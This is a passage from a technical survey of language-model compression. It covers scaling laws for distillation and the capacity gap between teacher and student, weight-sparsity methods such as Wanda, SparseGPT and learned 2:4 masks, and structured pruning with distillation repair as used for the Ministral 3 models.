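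The formula adds a penalty for imperfect imitation to the teacher's loss. The last bracket makes this penalty smaller for larger students and longer training. The factor L_T^(−c₀) makes it larger for better teachers. With the fitted value of 2.5 for c₀, this factor raises the penalty by 77% as the teacher's loss falls from 2.5 to 2.0. The square bracket compares the teacher's loss with the loss the student could reach by learning alone. If the teacher is much weaker than the student would be alone, the square bracket is close to zero and the student can match the teacher almost exactly. As the teacher gets stronger by comparison, the bracket approaches one and the full penalty applies.

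The formula doesn't include the teacher's size or training data. Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers at four fixed compute budgets, training large ones briefly and small ones for longer. When they plotted the students' losses against the teachers' losses, the points lay on smooth curves, so once the teacher's loss was known, its size didn't help predict the student's loss. Two teachers with the same loss should produce equally good students, so the developer can pick whichever costs less to run.

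The table uses the fitted constants to show how a capacity gap arises for a 198-million-parameter student trained on 128 billion tokens. Each teacher has trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and its loss comes from the same paper's formula for ordinary training.

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 546 million parameters | 2.51 | 2.54 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.25 | 2.45 |
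| 7.75 billion | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| 30 billion (larger than any tested) | 1.83 | 2.50 |
| None (ordinary training) | | 2.48 |

The 1.82-billion-parameter teacher produces the best student, and the 30-billion one produces a student slightly worse than ordinary training would. These differences are small, and the formula's predictions can be off by up to about 1%, or 0.025 here, so it can't identify the best teacher precisely. Busbridge and colleagues also observed the capacity gap directly in their experiments. The KL divergence between teacher and student grew with every improvement in the teacher, and the student matched the teacher worst where the teacher was most confident.

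They also proved that a gap can occur in a simplified mathematical setting. Suppose the correct function has nine components, each with the value 1, and the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) can't exceed 1.5. A teacher that can represent only the first four components gives each the value 0.75. A teacher that can represent all nine has to give each a smaller value, 0.5, to stay within the limit. The second teacher is closer to the correct function, with an error of 1.5 against 2.3, but it is less accurate on the first four components. A student that can represent only those four therefore does worse when it copies the second teacher, with an error of 2.4 instead of 2.3.

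This doesn't prove that large transformers fail for the same reason. But in a small experiment with simple networks, training the teacher on more data eventually harmed the student, as enlarging the teacher did. That result fits the explanation, and it means a developer can't avoid the gap just by choosing a small teacher.

### When ordinary training is the better use of compute

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation uses compute more efficiently than ordinary training only if two conditions hold:

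- The teacher already exists, or will have uses beyond training one student.
- The student's training budget is below a threshold, which grows with the student's size.

If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, using all the compute to train the student directly works at least as well. Distillation speeds up learning but doesn't change which functions a network of a given size can represent. With enough text, ordinary training finds the best of these functions, while distillation does so only with exactly the right teacher.

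An existing teacher still has to process every training token. As a rough rule, training takes 6 operations per parameter per token and a forward pass takes 2. A student with 1 billion parameters therefore needs 6 billion operations per token, and a 10-billion-parameter teacher adds 20 billion for its forward pass. The total is 26 billion, so the same compute could train the student on 4.3 times as much text without a teacher.

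The scaling law gives an estimate of which is worth more. The table compares ways to train the 1-billion-parameter student, with compute shown relative to ordinary training on 20 billion tokens.

| Training | Tokens (billions) | Relative cost | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 10B teacher, outputs already stored | 20 | 1 | 2.27 |
| 10B teacher, run during training | 20 | 4.3 | 2.27 |
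| Ordinary | 87 | 4.3 | 2.25 |
| 3B teacher with the same loss, run during training | 20 | 2 | 2.27 |
| Ordinary | 40 | 2 | 2.31 |

Running the 10-billion-parameter teacher during training gives no improvement over ordinary training with the same compute, since the difference of 0.02 is within the formula's error. Distillation is clearly better if the outputs are already stored, or if the developer has only 20 billion tokens of suitable text. It is also better with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, but that row is an extrapolation. To match the larger teacher's loss, the smaller one would have had to train on about 4 trillion tokens, far more than Busbridge and colleagues tested. Their own optimisation also favours a small teacher trained for much longer than usual when running the teacher is the main use of compute.

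The advice reverses for a developer who trains a teacher, stores its outputs and reuses them for many students. The teacher then runs only once over the text, so its size matters less, and training it on the usual 20 or so tokens per parameter reaches a given loss with the least compute. If the developer trains and runs the teacher for only one student, the teacher's best size grows with the budget until it slightly exceeds the student's, and then stops growing.

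Storing complete outputs also takes a lot of space. Busbridge and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens. At four bytes per probability, each position in the text takes 129 KB, and their whole web collection of about 2 trillion tokens would take 260 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 largest probabilities, with two bytes to identify each token, cuts this to about 0.8 KB per position, or 15 terabytes for 20 billion tokens. Training on these shortened distributions alone raised the student's loss by 0.11, which would cancel the gain in the table above. When the researchers gave the true next token 30% of the weight in the loss, the student's loss came within 0.01 of that of a student trained on complete distributions.

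### Tests of the law on other models

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers of four sizes and distilled each into a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The table shows six of the teachers. The last three columns give the student's improvement over ordinary training in perplexity on text from the training collection, perplexity on 11 other collections, and accuracy on 15 benchmarks.

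| Teacher's parameters and tokens | Teacher's perplexity | Same collection | Other text | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 30B tokens | 16.3 | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 1.7B, 50B tokens | 12.1 | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300B tokens | 10.2 | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 3.8B, 50B tokens | 10.3 | +3.0% | +6.1% | +3.4% |
| 8.0B, 30B tokens | 10.0 | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
| 8.0B, 300B tokens | 6.8 | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

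Three of these teachers have a perplexity of about 10, although their sizes range from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On text from the training collection, their students improved by nearly the same amount, as the scaling law predicts. On other text, the gains ranged from 5.4% to 7.6%. The teacher's loss therefore seems to determine how well the student predicts text similar to the training collection, but it is a less reliable guide to the student's performance on other text.

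The strongest teacher was not the best on any of the three measures. On benchmarks, its student gained less than the students of much weaker teachers. Lu and Liu also stress that teachers weaker than the student can help, but the evidence is limited for the weakest teachers, and the smallest one in the table made perplexity worse on both kinds of text. Lu and Liu also trained each teacher-student pair with six weightings of teacher and true text and reported the best result for each measure, which inflates small gains.

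These comparisons leave out the compute needed to run the teacher. An 8-billion-parameter teacher raises this student's training compute to about 2.6 times the usual amount. The best distilled student reached a perplexity of about 11.7 on the training collection, while ordinary training on 100 billion tokens, with twice the usual compute, reached a lower perplexity of 11.2. The 1.7-billion-parameter teacher adds only a third to the training compute, but a developer who has it doesn't need the student, because the teacher is the same size and has a higher benchmark accuracy (43.2%, compared with roughly 41.8%).

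Lu and Liu found that training on the teacher's outputs alone was generally worse than mixing in the true text, while Busbridge and colleagues recommend using the teacher's outputs alone by default. Their results disagree less than this suggests. In both studies, weak teachers worked best when their outputs were given a low weight. Busbridge and colleagues found little difference between weights above one half, and the best weight for most of Lu and Liu's strongest teachers was between 0.6 and 1.

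### A fixed ratio of teacher to student

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers a simpler rule, the "law of capacity gap", which puts the best teacher at about 2.5 times the student's size. Zhang, Li and colleagues derived it from GPT-2 and Pythia models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The fit is almost perfect, but each family has only four to six models, so the best teacher size could lie well between two of those tested.

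They then distilled 3-billion-parameter students from two LLaMA2 models. The 7-billion-parameter teacher was close to the recommended ratio, and its student scored 28.5% on MMLU and 22.5 on the reading test DROP. The 13-billion-parameter teacher's student scored 26.8% and 18.9. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the DROP scores are more informative.

Every student in this work began as a pruned copy of its teacher. Pruning a 13-billion-parameter teacher to 3 billion removes far more of the network than pruning a 7-billion-parameter teacher to the same size, and this may explain the weaker student's results as much as the teacher's strength does. Busbridge and colleagues treat the fixed ratio as a special case that applies when every teacher has trained on the usual number of tokens for its size. The ratio is a reasonable first guess for someone who prunes a model and then retrains it with the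 original as teacher. For a student that starts from random weights, the teacher's loss and the student's token budget are better guides.

### A different teacher for each stage

The best teacher can also change during one student's training. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small models that the company Mistral made by pruning and distillation. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the researchers compared two teachers during pre-training: Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, and the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. The smaller teacher gave consistently better benchmark results, even though the comparison ignored the larger teacher's extra computation. Mistral Medium 3 was the better teacher later, when the student was trained to follow instructions.

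The pre-training result agrees with the scaling law but may have another explanation. The student started as a pruned copy of Mistral Small 3.1, which may have made that teacher's outputs easier to reproduce. *Ministral 3* does not explain why the result reverses in later training. A developer who has both models can compare them as fine-tuning teachers with little compute, because fine-tuning uses far less text than pre-training.

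The teacher's own training also mattered. During pre-training of the 3-billion-parameter student, using an instruction-tuned version of Mistral Small as the teacher instead of the base version greatly improved the student's mathematics and code but made almost no difference to its factual knowledge. For fine-tuning, *Ministral 3* reports that a teacher trained on human preferences was always substantially better than one without that step, and that the advantage remained after the student's own preference training.

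Less is known about distillation on written answers or on the student's own text. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to hold for teacher-written answers but did not test this. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have also found a capacity gap for written reasoning, and asks whether the usual evaluations reflect the choices developers face. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) looks for similar laws in on-policy training, and accepts a relationship as a law only if it predicts results for a model size left out of the fit.

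### How small the student can be

The scaling law predicts loss on general text, which may matter little to a company that needs a model for one narrow job. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) at NVIDIA repeatedly pruned and distilled Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter decoder, to sort financial headlines into 35 event types. As the model shrank, its performance on the headlines declined gradually and predictably, and it remained useful at 16% of its original size. Its scores on general-knowledge tests collapsed much earlier in the process.

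The training examples affected this trade-off. Students trained only on the teacher's labels recovered none of the general knowledge lost in pruning, and some lost more. Students also trained on the teacher's written reasoning recovered some of it. A developer who expects the model to take on other tasks later therefore has a reason to include the reasoning, even though it makes the examples longer.

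The headline scores measure agreement with the teacher, because its labels served as the correct answers, so they don't show how often either model was right. Ghita and colleagues also distilled the teacher into a student of the same size. This test indicated that the training procedure accounted for about twice as much of the lost performance as compression did. A developer should run the same test before concluding that a student is too small, since a larger student would not fix a problem in the training.

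## Replacing weight matrices with sparse ones

Sparse approximation keeps the original network, with all its layers at full width, whereas distillation trains a second one. It replaces each weight matrix with another of the same shape that contains many zeros. The matrix's sparsity is the share of its entries that are zero. In unstructured sparsity, the zeros can be anywhere in the matrix. 2:4 sparsity requires at least two zeros among every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some GPUs can exploit.

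### The problem for one layer

Let W be a weight matrix of the trained model, and let the columns of X be the vectors that reach it when the model reads a small set of sample texts. The task is to find a matrix Ŵ with at most k non-zero entries that minimises

‖WX − ŴX‖²

A solver chooses which weights to keep and what values to give them, so as to minimize the total squared difference between the outputs of the original and sparse matrices. For any given set of positions, finding the best values is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution. Choosing the positions is the hard part. A row of an attention matrix in LLaMA-7B has 4,096 weights, and there are about 10¹²³¹ ways to keep half of them. The 2:4 rule, which keeps two weights in each group of four, allows only six choices per group, but a row has 1,024 groups, so about 10⁷⁹⁷ combinations remain. *MaskPro* (2025) identifies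 this search space as one of the two main obstacles to finding good 2:4 patterns. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) notes that choosing positions and values together is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Every practical method is therefore an approximation. Treating each matrix separately is already an approximation, because the formula doesn't measure how well the whole model predicts text, but it makes the second-order methods of the 1990s feasible again. Hassibi and Stork's table of interactions is far too large for a whole modern model, but the output error of one matrix depends on the inputs only through H = XXᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of input dimensions varies together. For a width of 4,096, H has about 17 million entries, and all rows of W share it.

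### Magnitude and movement pruning

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. It needs no sample inputs, and it would solve the layer problem exactly (apart from the 2:4 rule) if all input dimensions had the same size and were uncorrelated. Small image-recognition networks can usually lose half their weights this way with very little harm.

Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, found a weakness when a developer prunes BERT while fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning barely changes most weights, so the smallest ones are nearly the same before and after, and magnitude pruning makes almost no use of the task's data. Movement pruning keeps the weights that fine-tuning pushes away from zero. Each weight w has a score that accumulates over the training steps:

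S = −Σ (∂L/∂w) · w

L is the training loss. The score rises when training moves the weight away from zero. Pruning may therefore remove a weight of 0.5 that training keeps pushing down and keep a weight of 0.05 that training keeps pushing up. Removed weights' scores are still updated, so the weights can return. The best version, soft movement pruning, keeps every weight whose score exceeds a single network-wide threshold, so some layers can keep more weights than others.

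The table shows accuracy on MNLI and F1 on SQuAD when 10% or 3% of the weights in BERT's layers remain. The full model scores 84.5 and 88.1.

| Method | MNLI, 10% | MNLI, 3% | SQuAD, 10% | SQuAD, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 77.8 | 68.9 | 78.5 | 54.5 |
| Soft movement | 80.7 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 79.9 |
| Soft movement with distillation | 81.2 | 79.5 | 84.9 | 82.3 |

Movement pruning works better than magnitude pruning only at high sparsity, and it did worse when more than 70% of the weights remained. The 3% figure excludes the embedding table. The layers keep 2.6 million weights and the table has another 23 million, so the whole model still has nearly a quarter of BERT's parameters.

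When trained with distillation and cut to 10% of its weights, the pruned model scores within a point of DistilBERT on both tests, although DistilBERT's layers have five times as many weights. But a developer has to repeat the pruning for every task, and Sanh, Wolf and Rush saw no significant speedup from the zeroed weights with standard software.

### Wanda

Two methods from 2023 prune large decoders without any training, using only sample inputs. The simpler one is Wanda, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed around a peculiarity of these models. A few dimensions of their hidden states are about 100 times as large as the rest, so a small weight that multiplies one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Wanda's score is the size of the weight times the norm of its input over all the sample tokens:

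score = |w| · ‖x‖

Suppose an output depends on four weights and two of them have to go.

| Weight | Input norm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Magnitude pruning keeps the weights 0.5 and 0.3. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared error is the sum of the squared scores of the removed weights, which is 2.0² + 0.2² = 4.04 here. Wanda keeps 0.5 and −0.2, and its squared error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. The squared score is the saliency that Le Cun and colleagues defined in 1989, but computed for the layer's output error instead of the training error.

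Wanda compares weights only within a row, so every output loses the same share of its weights. On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, this gave a perplexity of 7.26 on Wikipedia text, while comparing weights across the whole matrix gave 7.95. Choosing freely across the matrix ought to produce a smaller output error, so the result suggests that a layer's output error is an imperfect measure of the model's quality. Sun, Liu and colleagues found no benefit from comparing within rows in image classifiers.

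The comparison group also matters for magnitude pruning. Comparing weights within rows lowered perplexity from 17.29 to 13.41, and comparing them within columns lowered it to 8.86. All the weights in a column multiply the same input, so ignoring the input's size does no harm there.

The method also needs very little data. With one sample text instead of the usual 128, the perplexity rose only to 7.66. Which inputs count as large still depends on the choice of texts, so the model can perform worse in languages missing from the sample.

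### SparseGPT

Wanda does not account for correlations between inputs or adjust the weights it keeps. Suppose a row has the weights 1 and 0.5, and their inputs both have norm 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Removing the 0.5 produces a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25 in the row's output. Because the inputs are correlated, raising the remaining weight from 1 to 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 reduces this error to 0.09.

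SparseGPT makes such corrections with Hassibi and Stork's formulas. When weight m goes, the best change to the other weights in the row and the resulting error are

change = −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) · (column m of H⁻¹)

error = wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

In the example, both diagonal entries of H⁻¹ are 1 / (1 − 0.8²) = 2.78. Removing the 0.5 increases the error by 0.25 / 2.78 = 0.09, while removing the 1 would increase it by 0.36.

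After each removal, the formulas require the inverse of H for the remaining weights. Different rows lose different weights, so each row would require its own inverse, or 4,096 large inversions for a single matrix. Frantar and Alistarh avoid this by working through the columns from left to right, in all rows at once. When a row loses its weight in the current column, only the weights to the right change. The same inverse therefore works for all rows at each step, the one for the columns still to come. Computing the whole sequence of inverses takes about as much work as one extra inversion, and the total work falls by a factor roughly equal to the model's width.

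SparseGPT chooses which weights to set to zero for 128 columns at a time, so that each choice takes earlier corrections into account. It pruned models with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on one A100 GPU. Wanda took half a second to compute its scores for LLaMA-7B, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT. For complete runs on LLaMA-2-7B, however, *ROSE* (Su and Wang, 2026) reports a difference of only about three minutes, with Wanda taking 1.75 minutes and SparseGPT 4.76.

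### What these methods achieved in 2023

The table shows perplexities on Wikipedia text, as Sun, Liu and colleagues measured them without any retraining.

| Model and sparsity | Dense | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, 50% | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-7B, 2:4 | 5.68 | 42.13 | 11.00 | 11.53 |
| LLaMA-65B, 50% | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-65B, 2:4 | 3.56 | 7.11 | 6.28 | 6.25 |
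| LLaMA-2-70B, 50% | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, 2:4 | 3.12 | 6.33 | 5.40 | 5.16 |

Wanda and SparseGPT perform almost equally well at 50% sparsity, even though only SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights, so the adjustment gains little at that level. It matters more at higher sparsity. At 70%, adding weight updates to Wanda lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7, which is still too high to be useful, given the dense model's 5.68.

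Both papers conclude that larger models are easier to prune. Pruning to 50% sparsity with Wanda lowered average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks by 5.8 points for LLaMA-7B and only 0.3 for LLaMA-65B. The advantage of size is less clear in perplexity, which at 50% sparsity rises by 1.5 for the smallest model in the table and 0.9 for the largest, or about 27% over the dense model in both cases. The best result is for the older OPT-175B, where SparseGPT lowered perplexity from 8.35 to 8.21 at 50% sparsity and raised it to 8.74 at 2:4. Frantar and Alistarh suspect that such models have more parameters than they need.

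They also combined 50% sparsity with four-bit weights. Storing half the weights at four bits each, plus one bit per position to mark the zeros, takes as much space as storing every weight at three bits. OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.29 with the combination and 8.68 with three-bit weights, so removing half the weights and rounding the rest to four bits did less harm than rounding all of them to three.

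The other alternative is to use a smaller dense model. LLaMA-65B at 50% sparsity scored 66.7% on the seven tasks, compared with 65.4% for the dense LLaMA-30B. With the 2:4 pattern, however, LLaMA-2-13B dropped to 55.0%, below the 59.7% of the dense LLaMA-2-7B.

Sun, Liu and colleagues closed much of the gap with the original model by fine-tuning the pruned LLaMA-7B on general text for up to three days on four GPUs, keeping the removed weights at zero. Perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98 at 50% sparsity and from 11.53 to 7.02 at 2:4 sparsity.

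### Better order, and an added low-rank matrix

SparseGPT prunes columns from left to right, so when it reaches the right edge, few weights remain that can be adjusted to compensate. In some layers, the most important columns are near that edge. Su and Wang's ROSE uses Wanda's scores to estimate the damage that pruning will do in each column, moves the columns with the highest estimated damage to the front, runs SparseGPT, and restores the original order. It reorders columns only in layers where the estimated damage varies a lot between groups of columns.

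Another method replaces W with the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank one, which is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a low-rank part of rank 128 needs about a million numbers, 6% of the original 16.8 million. A developer who wants to store half as many numbers could use 6% of the original count for the low-rank part and 44% for the sparse part. The low-rank part can represent broad patterns that affect many outputs, leaving the sparse part to represent the exceptions.

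*HASSLE-free* (2025) and *3BASiL* (2026) pose this as the layer problem above, with Ŵ = S + L, where S is sparse and L has limited rank. According to *Compression Trinity* (2026), *HASSLE-free* showed that magnitude pruning and Wanda are special cases of a procedure that alternately improves S and L. OATS, another sparse-plus-low-rank method, first scales the weights according to the size of their inputs to preserve the dimensions with unusually large inputs.

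Su and Wang compared these methods on LLaMA-3-8B, whose dense perplexity is 6.14.

| Sparsity | Wanda | OATS (sparse plus low-rank) | SparseGPT | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23.3 | 16.3 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| 70% | 123.8 | 88.9 | 40.5 | 40.3 |
| 80% | 987 | 771 | 203 | 172 |

OATS improved on Wanda but not on SparseGPT, and it took 572 minutes to compress LLaMA-2-7B, while ROSE took five minutes. ROSE helped most when the model was already unusable. Its improvement under the 2:4 rule matters more in practice but is small, from 16.3 to 15.8.

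Approximating a weight matrix as the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one may work poorly if the model wasn't trained for it. *SALAAD* (2026) reports that when a standard algorithm split the weights of an ordinary one-billion-parameter LLaMA model this way, the low-rank part still had a high rank and the sparse part was only moderately sparse. *SALAAD* therefore trains the model towards this structure from the start. The standard algorithm used only the weights, without sample inputs, so the result doesn't rule out a good match on the inputs that a layer receives in practice.

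### Learning where the zeros go

The methods described so far choose which weights to remove based on each weight's effect on one layer. A learned mask, a matrix of ones and zeros that marks which weights stay, is instead trained to reduce the loss of the whole model. For 2:4 sparsity, MaskLLM gives each of the six possible patterns in every group of four weights a trainable probability. It leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the probabilities to make the pruned model predict text better.

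Learning a number for every possible pattern takes a lot of memory, since each group of four weights needs six extra numbers. The 4:8 pattern, which keeps four of every eight weights, needs 70 per group. In *Reservoir of Importance*, Dinh, Ta and colleagues (2026) instead learn one number per weight and sample which weights to keep according to these numbers. A group of four then needs four numbers instead of six, and a group of eight needs eight instead of 70. *LEAP* (2026) extends learned masks to unstructured sparsity, where listing all the patterns is impossible. It gives each weight its own probability of being kept and trains these probabilities for about 2,000 steps.

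*ProxSparse* (2025) learns 2:4 masks by gradually shrinking the less important weights in each group. On LLaMA-2-13B, *UniPruning* (2025) reports an average accuracy across six tasks of 58.2% for the dense model, 48.3% for Wanda, 51.0% for *ProxSparse* and 51.2% for its own method. *ProxSparse*'s learned mask thus recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost with Wanda.

At least for models of this size, meeting the 2:4 rule without loss requires changing the surviving weights as well as choosing the zeros better. *CAST* (2025) trains weights and masks together. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that CAST and a similar method, AST, produced 2:4 versions of LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 with no loss on the tests these projects used.

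### A different sparsity for each layer

SparseGPT and Wanda remove the same share of weights from every matrix, although pruning some layers harms accuracy more than pruning others. Frantar and Alistarh applied the 2:4 pattern to two thirds of the layers in two very large models and got the best accuracy when they left the last third dense.

In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) used another language model to make this choice. In each round, Google's Gemini 3 Flash received statistics on every layer of a Qwen3 model and chose which layers to prune further. It then received the resulting change in perplexity before the next round. If perplexity rose by more than 15% in one round, the software undid that round's pruning. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after pruning removed about half the weights in its matrices (43% of all parameters). FreebaseQA tests factual knowledge.

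| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | FreebaseQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 77.4 | 50.6 | 9.7 |
| Sparsity chosen per layer | 56.7 | 25.2 | 19.1 |
| Magnitude pruning, 4:8 | 36.3 | 1.3 | 60.7 |
| Magnitude pruning, 2:4 | 31.4 | 0.2 | 103.0 |

The comparison provides little evidence about the value of choosing layers, because magnitude pruning is the weakest available baseline and was restricted to a fixed pattern, while the new method was not. Plain Wanda at a uniform 50% would have been the natural control, since the new method uses Wanda's score within each layer. The absolute results are more informative, as this model lost half of its factual answers and 21 points on MMLU.

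A single threshold for the whole network is a simpler way to let sparsity vary, provided that scores from different layers are comparable. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, using OPT-125M at 90% sparsity with continued training. With a second-order score, the shared threshold lowered perplexity from 44.5 to 43.8. When the score was weight magnitude, it raised perplexity from 47.6 to 54.8, because some matrices have smaller weights throughout and lost almost all of them.

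### How sparse a current model can be without retraining

Removing half the weights from models released since 2024 does more harm than the often-repeated claim of almost no loss in quality suggests. At 60% sparsity, the perplexity of LLaMA-3-8B more than doubled even with the best method in Su and Wang's test. Smaller models degrade more. *OPTIMA* (2025) solves the least-squares problem for the surviving weights more exactly than SparseGPT does, but at 60% sparsity the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B still rose from 7.8 to 22.7, and its average accuracy on six tasks fell from 58.0% to 43.5%. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) also reports that simple scores fail rapidly beyond 60%, in this case on LLaMA-2-13B.

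Very large models tolerate more sparsity, but they should be compared with smaller dense models. LLaMA-2-70B pruned to 70% sparsity with ROSE keeps about 21 billion weights and averaged 65.5% on seven tasks, while the dense LLaMA-2-7B averaged 66.7% on the same tasks. Without retraining, 50% sparsity is therefore a sensible upper limit, and even at that level a developer should test the pruned model on knowledge and reasoning.

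### How far retraining extends the limit

Continued training raises the limit considerably. Jang and colleagues score each weight w as ½vw², the same formula Le Cun and colleagues used. The curvature estimate v is a running average of squared gradients that the training software already keeps, so the score takes almost no extra computation. They prune in 50 rounds over the first half of a training run and let the model recover between rounds. They remove most of the weights in the early rounds, so a model with a final sparsity of 90% reaches 52% a quarter of the way through pruning and 79% halfway through.

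The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text. The last two columns give the gradually pruned model's accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and NQ-Open's factual questions. Both kinds of retraining used 524 million tokens.

| Sparsity | SparseGPT only | SparseGPT, then retraining | Gradual pruning | GSM8K | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 87.6 | 25.9 |
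| 70% | 20.4 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 28.1 | 14.4 |
| 90% | 369 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 1,857 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 99% | about 38,000 | 38.0 | 23.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The model loses two thirds of its arithmetic ability at 70% sparsity and practically all of it at 90%, although its perplexity suggests only a moderate loss at 70% and a tolerable one even at 95%. One test problem asks what a worker earns for 45 hours when the last five pay a higher rate. At 70% sparsity, the model correctly calculated the overtime rate of $12 but added it only once instead of five times. At 95%, it repeated phrases from the question.

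Some of this loss may come from the retraining text, a general mixture of web pages, papers and code, rather than from the missing weights. Retraining the dense model on the same text would show how much. Jang and colleagues worked with base models and suggest that later training for reasoning could restore part of the lost ability.

The gradual schedule helps only at high sparsity. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared it with pruning in one step, using the same amount of training. On LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity, perplexity was 21.0 with gradual pruning and 34.2 without it, and four stages gave most of the gain. At 50%, pruning in one step was slightly better.

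ETAPS reduces the memory needed for retraining by freezing the original weights and training small corrections to a limited number of the weights left after pruning. It pruned LLaMA-2-7B in 1.7 hours on one H200 GPU. Jang and colleagues needed about ten hours on four A100s to prune the same model, but they reached a perplexity of 11.6 at 90% sparsity, compared with 21.0 for ETAPS. Much of the difference comes from their training on eight times as much text. With the same amount of text as ETAPS, their method reached 18.8.

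At 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-7B pruned by ETAPS averaged 38.8% on seven multiple-choice tasks, compared with 60.2% for the dense model and 32.8% for a version ruined by magnitude pruning. The ETAPS model thus kept only about a fifth of the dense model's lead over the ruined version. At 70% sparsity, it kept about 60% of that lead.

Small dense models are again the baseline to beat. Jang and colleagues pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B by 67%, leaving about as many weights as the dense Qwen2.5-0.5B has. The pruned model had a perplexity of 12.0, compared with 12.9 for the dense one. This advantage is real but small for a model that also has to store the positions of its weights and needs special software to run faster. The result was much worse at a larger scale. LLaMA-2-70B keeps about seven billion weights at 90% sparsity, and its perplexity after ETAPS was 11.7, compared with 5.5 for the dense LLaMA-2-7B,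 which has the same number of weights.

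## Removing whole layers and dimensions, then repairing by distillation

Structured pruning removes whole layers, attention heads or dimensions, leaving a smaller dense model that runs faster on ordinary software. This damages the model more than zeroing scattered weights would, because it removes useful weights along with useless ones. Developers therefore repair the pruned model by distillation, with the original model as teacher. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at NVIDIA worked out the usual procedure for language models in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) and called the resulting models Minitron. They score the parts of the network on sample inputs, remove the lowest-scoring parts, and train what is left to reproduce the original model's probabilities.

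### Ministral 3 step by step

Mistral used a version of this procedure for its Ministral 3 models. It cut Mistral Small 3.1 from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion and trained the smaller model by distillation. It then repeated both steps on the result to get an 8-billion-parameter model, and again to get a 3-billion-parameter one.

| Model | Layers | Width | Feed-forward units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
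| 14B | 40 | 5,120 | 16,384 |
| 8B | 34 | 4,096 | 14,336 |
| 3B | 26 | 3,072 | 9,216 |

Mistral scores layers first. A layer's score is the length of the hidden state that leaves it divided by the length of the one that enters it, averaged over many tokens. If a layer turns vectors of length 10 into vectors of length 10.1, it scores 1.01 and goes before a layer that scores 1.3. According to *Ministral 3*, this ratio works well and is simpler than removing each layer in turn and testing the model. It would miss a layer that changed a vector's direction but not its length. Block Influence, one of the scores that Muralidharan and colleagues tried, measures the direction instead:

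BI = 1 − average of (x_in · x_out) / (|x_in| |x_out|)

The second step reduces the width. Every layer adds its output to the same running vector, so the same dimensions must be removed from every layer. Mistral applies principal component analysis to hidden states from all layers, which finds new axes ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are almost always equal, as in (3, 3) and (−2, −2). Deleting either one loses half of the vector's squared length. After a 45-degree rotation of the axes, one number holds nearly all of the squared length, and the other can be deleted with little loss. Mistral uses a single rotation for the whole network and keeps the axes with the most variation.

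The third step removes feed-forward units. In these models, two matrices, W₁ and W₃, expand the token's vector, the block multiplies the two results together unit by unit, and W₂ shrinks the product back. A unit's score is its average activation on the sample inputs:

score = average of |SiLU(W₁x) · W₃x|

SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. Wanda's score multiplies an input by the weight applied to it, whereas this score ignores the size of the weights in W₂. Pruning could therefore keep a unit with high activation even if the weights applied to it in W₂ are tiny.

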